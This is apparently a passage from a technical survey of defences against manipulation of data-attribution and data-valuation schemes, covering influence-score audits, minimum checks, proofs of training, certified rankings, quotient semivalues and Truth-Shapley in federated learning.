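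A symmetry check would expose this swap. Because H⁻¹ is symmetric, the score of one example for a second must equal the score of the second for the first. Before the swap, training example 3 gets −3 for the test point at 1, and training example 1 gets −3 for the test point at 3. After the swap, these scores are −9 and −1. Two bureaus could pool a few records and run this check themselves. The check would miss a firm that replaced H with another symmetric matrix, for example by changing the damping.

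The audit is also impractical for the models that Yadav and colleagues attacked. They write in the main text that the number of queries grows with the number of features, but in the appendix they use the number of parameters. A classifier with 2,048 features and 101 classes has about 206,000 parameters, so the audit needs about 412,000 test points, but the Caltech-101 test set contains only 1,736 images. Just storing the first half of the gradients would take about 170 GB. The auditor also couldn't solve for the vectors as described, because the gradients for any one feature sum to zero across the classes, so the matrix of gradients has no inverse. She can fix this by leaving out the weights for one class.

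A much less demanding test is to submit the same input once with each possible label. For any training example, the scores weighted by the model's probability for each label must add up to zero. If the model gives two labels probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a training example that scores −3 for the likelier label must score +12 for the other. This test takes 101 queries for the Caltech-101 model and would catch a careless forger, but not one who keeps to the linear form.

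Honest firms could fail these tests too. The audit requires exact equality, but Yadav and colleagues computed their scores with LiSSA, whose results vary slightly from run to run. A usable version would need a tolerance, and a forger could work within it. An auditor who has the training data can avoid these problems by recalculating the scores, but will find no discrepancy if the firm applied the formula correctly to a misleading model.

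### Checking for a minimum

Yadav and colleagues briefly suggest two defences against misleading models but test neither. One is to check that the model is at least at a local minimum of its training loss, as influence functions assume.

To do this, the auditor calculates the average training gradient at the delivered parameters θ′. If the loss curves upwards by at least m in every direction, then

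‖θ′ − θ̂‖ ≤ ‖∇R(θ′)‖ / m

A small gradient therefore guarantees that the delivered model is close to the honest one. Yadav and colleagues let the parameters move by 0.05 to 0.5. With m = 0.01, the gradient would have to be smaller than 0.0005 to rule out even a move of 0.05.

The bank may not need the training data for a rough version of this check. At the minimum of the training loss, the influence scores for any test point add up to zero, if each example's loss includes its share of any penalty on the weights. If the firm delivers an estimate of 5 instead of 4 in the example of the mean, the correctly calculated scores for the test point at 1 are −16, −12, −8 and 20, which add up to −16. The bank can tell from this nonzero total that the model was altered, unless the firm also falsifies the scores.

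The check can fail even for a linear classifier. If the classifier can fit every training label and has no penalty on large weights, its loss has no minimum, because larger weights always reduce it further. For a single example with x = 1 and label +1, the gradient's size is 0.0067 at a weight of 5 and 0.000045 at a weight of 10. Scaling up the weights, as in the attack on fairness, would make such a model look closer to a minimum.

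The check has a more serious problem with deep networks, because honest engineers usually stop training before reaching a minimum of the loss. A strict check would reject most honestly trained models, while a looser one would give a dishonest trainer room to move the parameters, since she could add the auditor's threshold to her search as another constraint. Passing the check also proves less than it does for a convex loss, because a deep network may have many minima with different influence rankings.

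A trainer can also choose the objective to suit the model. For any convex training loss R and any parameters θ′, the function

R(θ) − ∇R(θ′) · θ

has a minimum at θ′. In the example of the mean, subtracting θ from the loss moves the minimum from 4 to 5. No bank would accept that extra term without a reason, but it might well accept a firm that gives recent loans more weight or discards records that look like errors, and those choices move the minimum too. The parties would have to agree on the objective before anyone could see which bureau it favours.

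### Proofs of training

The other suggestion is a zero-knowledge proof of training. The firm first publishes cryptographic commitments, which fix the data and starting parameters without revealing them. After training, it proves that running the agreed algorithm on the committed inputs produces the delivered model. The bank can verify the proof without seeing the data. Because the proof covers the steps of training instead of the end point, it works equally well for a network whose training stopped early.

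Yadav and colleagues cite two such systems for deep learning, zkDL by Haochen Sun and colleagues (2023) and one by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024), but don't report how much computation either requires. Producing a proof usually takes far longer than the calculation itself, and the time depends on the amount of arithmetic, because the proof has to account for all of it. For the Caltech-101 classifier, the predictions alone would take about 74 billion multiplications over 1,400 steps with 256 images each.

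If the loss is strictly convex, its minimum is unique, so the firm would only need to prove that the gradient at the delivered parameters is close to zero on the committed data. That takes one pass through the 6,941 training images, or about a fiftieth of the multiplications. This shortcut isn't available for deep networks, where the proof is probably needed most.

A valid proof would rule out the parameters found by the targeted attack, but a firm could still train twenty networks honestly with different random seeds, choose the one it prefers, and prove that it trained that one correctly. The bank can prevent this by supplying part of the seed after the firm has committed to everything else. The firm would also have to prove that it calculated the influence scores correctly, using damping and test cases that the parties fixed in advance. The proof shows which data the firm used, but not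 whether they are genuine.

### Certified rankings

Li and colleagues calculate how far a score could move if the training data shifted slightly. They use TRAK, whose score for training example i is φ(z_test)ᵀQ⁻¹φ(zᵢ). Here φ(z) is the gradient of the network's output for z, and Q is the average of φφᵀ over the training data plus a damping term. Around each score they put an interval:

score ± ε × L

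The radius ε limits how far the data may move on average, and L is the fastest rate at which the score can change. If the intervals of two training examples don't overlap, no shift within the radius can reverse their order, and the pair counts as certified.

When Li and colleagues measured the shift by ordinary distance between gradients, L was 77 million and they could not certify a single pair. The problem is Q⁻¹, which magnifies changes in directions where the training data vary little. In their network, the largest variance was about 270,000 times the smallest. They therefore adopted a distance that magnifies those directions too:

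d(z, z′) = √((φ(z) − φ(z′))ᵀQ⁻¹(φ(z) − φ(z′)))

In a direction with a variance of 0.0001, an ordinary step of 0.01 counts as a distance of 1. With this measure, L fell to 1.01 million, and 68.7 per cent of the pairs on CIFAR-10 were certified.

The two values of L are in different units, so the 76-fold drop doesn't mean that the scores became 76 times as stable. Much of the gain comes from allowing smaller changes in the directions where the scores are most sensitive, which are the directions an attacker would look for.

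Their formulas also show how small the permitted shift ε must be. The rate L is 2 × √s_test × √sᵢ × R, where s is the self-influence φᵀQ⁻¹φ and R is the largest √s in the training set. No score can exceed √s_test × √sᵢ in magnitude, so for an ordinary test point, the intervals of any two training examples overlap unless ε is below 1/(2R). The reported L implies that R is at least 71, so ε must be below about 0.007. If a seller supplies 1 per cent of the data, the certificate covers an average move of at most 0.7 per record, about a hundredth of R.

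Li and colleagues did not test the certificate against the Shadow or Outlier Attack. Several other changes fall outside it:

- They trained only the last layer of a ResNet-18, with 5,130 parameters, and the calculation holds the gradients fixed. It leaves out any change in the gradients when the buyer retrains a whole network on the altered data.
- The intervals ignore terms that grow with the square of the shift.
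- A misleading model can have perfectly stable rankings.

The share of certified pairs is also a poor guide to payments under a top-k rule, because those payments depend on the examples just above and below the threshold. These examples have close scores, and their intervals are the most likely to overlap.

### Merging copies before payment

Burnat and Davidson address copies and false names with quotient semivalues. A semivalue, such as the Shapley or Banzhaf value, is a weighted average of a participant's marginal contributions. The buyer groups the submitted records into clusters, using evidence such as matching files, similar content or a common source, and replaces each cluster with a standard version, for instance by keeping one of several identical copies. The buyer then calculates a semivalue for each cluster, rather than for each registered name, and divides the cluster's payment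 among the names in it.

They tested this on artificial data with eight providers, each holding 60 examples, and repeated the experiment 50 times. The table shows a dishonest provider's payment as a multiple of its honest payment, using Shapley values throughout.

| Attack | Paid by name | Clusters by similarity | Clusters by record source | True owners known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies under false names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
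| Near-copies under false names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Different records split between three names | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Copying now loses money, but splitting pays as well as before because the records under the three names have nothing in common. Stopping splitting requires evidence about the accounts, such as shared ownership or licences.

Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can give every reported name its exact Shapley value and also remove all gains from false names. The earlier example of two providers whose data are worth nothing apart is enough to prove this. Burnat and Davidson's own method avoids this problem by giving up exact Shapley payments for names. They prove that it removes all gains from false names, but only if the fraud leaves the clusters, the clusters' standard versions and each owner's share unchanged, which is difficult to ensure in practice.

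When two credit bureaus sell the same records and a subsidiary of one submits a third copy, the buyer can merge all three copies into one cluster. But if it divides the cluster's payment equally among the three names, the bureau and its subsidiary together collect ⅔. Dividing the payment equally among owners would restore the ½ that the bureau would receive without the third copy, but the buyer has to know that the subsidiary belongs to the bureau.

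A loose similarity threshold can merge the records of honest competitors. At a threshold of 0.85, a provider that split different records between false names received 1.84 times its honest payment, more than it received without clustering. The right threshold depends on the data. Thresholds of 0.90 and above removed the gain for near-copies of CIFAR-10 images, while news articles required thresholds of 0.90 or below. The researchers propose estimating a safe range before any payments are made. For STL-10, an image collection they had held back for testing, they predicted that thresholds of 0.78 and above would work. The gain was 1.70 at 0.75 and disappeared at 0.80 and above.

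None of these experiments involved influence functions, where splitting is less of a problem. Each record has its own influence score, so dividing a fixed set of records between several names doesn't change their total score. Burnat and Davidson suggest a similar remedy for Shapley payments, based on the Faithful Group Shapley Value that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2025. The buyer values each cluster separately and pays a provider the sum for its clusters, regardless of how the provider arranges them. This requires much more computation when most records are unique. A 2026 proposal by the same group, the Priority-Aware Shapley Value, accounts for which records derive from which, but it requires trustworthy information about their origins.

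### Truthful valuation in federated learning

In federated learning, a client can raise its Shapley value by using the wrong data when the server retrains the model on partial data sets. Zheng and colleagues remove this incentive with a measure called Truth-Shapley. It calculates each client's total value only from runs in which every participating client uses all its data, then divides it among the client's blocks of data.

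In the earlier example, client A has two blocks and client B has one. Truth-Shapley compares only four cases: no data (counted as zero), A's data (80 per cent accuracy), B's data (60) and both (90). A's value is

½ × 80 + ½ × (90 − 60) = 55

and B's is 35. A gains nothing by corrupting a block in a partial run, since no such run affects its total.

The attack on ordinary Shapley values did not change Truth-Shapley in the experiments. This follows from the design, because the attack misreports data only where doing so would affect the attacker's total. Truth-Shapley was also useful for selecting data. In the setting with shared columns, the model trained on the two blocks with the highest Truth-Shapley values had an accuracy of 90.6 per cent with or without the attack.

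The guarantee assumes that each client expects its full, real data set to give the best model it can produce. If A has held back better data and uses them in the run on its own data, raising the accuracy from 80 to 86, its value rises from 55 to 58. A client can also still misreport in partial runs to move value between its own blocks, which could matter when the server keeps only blocks whose value is above some minimum.

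Truth-Shapley also gives clients a reason to register under false names. If A registers its two blocks as separate clients, the three clients are interchangeable and each gets 30, so A collects 60 instead of 55. A server that uses Truth-Shapley would therefore need to verify its clients' identities.

### A filter that missed the attacker

Truth-Shapley does not address the attack in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, in which a client adds synthetic images during the actual training. Gao and colleagues write that no defence yet exists specifically for client-level attribution in federated learning. They overlook Truth-Shapley, though no such defence exists against their own attack.

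In an experiment with ten clients, geometry-based trimming, a standard defence against clients that try to damage the model, was worse at identifying dishonest clients than picking a client at random. In each round of trimming, the server discards changes to the weights that lie far from most of the others. A client counted as detected in any round in which the server discarded its changes. Precision, the share of detected clients that were dishonest, was 0.00 on CIFAR-10, 0.02 on FashionMNIST and 0.01 on SVHN, compared with 0.10 for a random pick.

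The result is worse than chance, probably because the dishonest client looked more typical than the honest ones. It had adjusted its synthetic images to match the direction and size of a normal change, while honest clients with only a few classes of images can look unusual. Trimming could therefore penalize clients with rare data and miss the attacker. This result covers only one defence in three settings, but any filter based on direction and size would have the same problem.

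The table sets out the defences by attacker.

| Attacker | Thing altered | Defence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation firm | Reported scores | Consistency audit | False scores with the same linear form pass |
| Valuation firm | Model parameters | Minimum check | Honest networks may fail, and the firm may choose the objective |
| Valuation firm | Training process | Zero-knowledge proof | Heavy computation, and a choice between honest runs |
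| Data seller | Content of records | Certified rankings | Larger changes, and retraining of the whole network |
| Data seller | Copies and false names | Quotient semivalues | Splits without shared records, and false merges |
| Federated client | Data used during valuation | Truth-Shapley | Better data held back, and false names |
| Federated client | Data used during training | Geometry-based trimming | Synthetic data that imitate normal changes |
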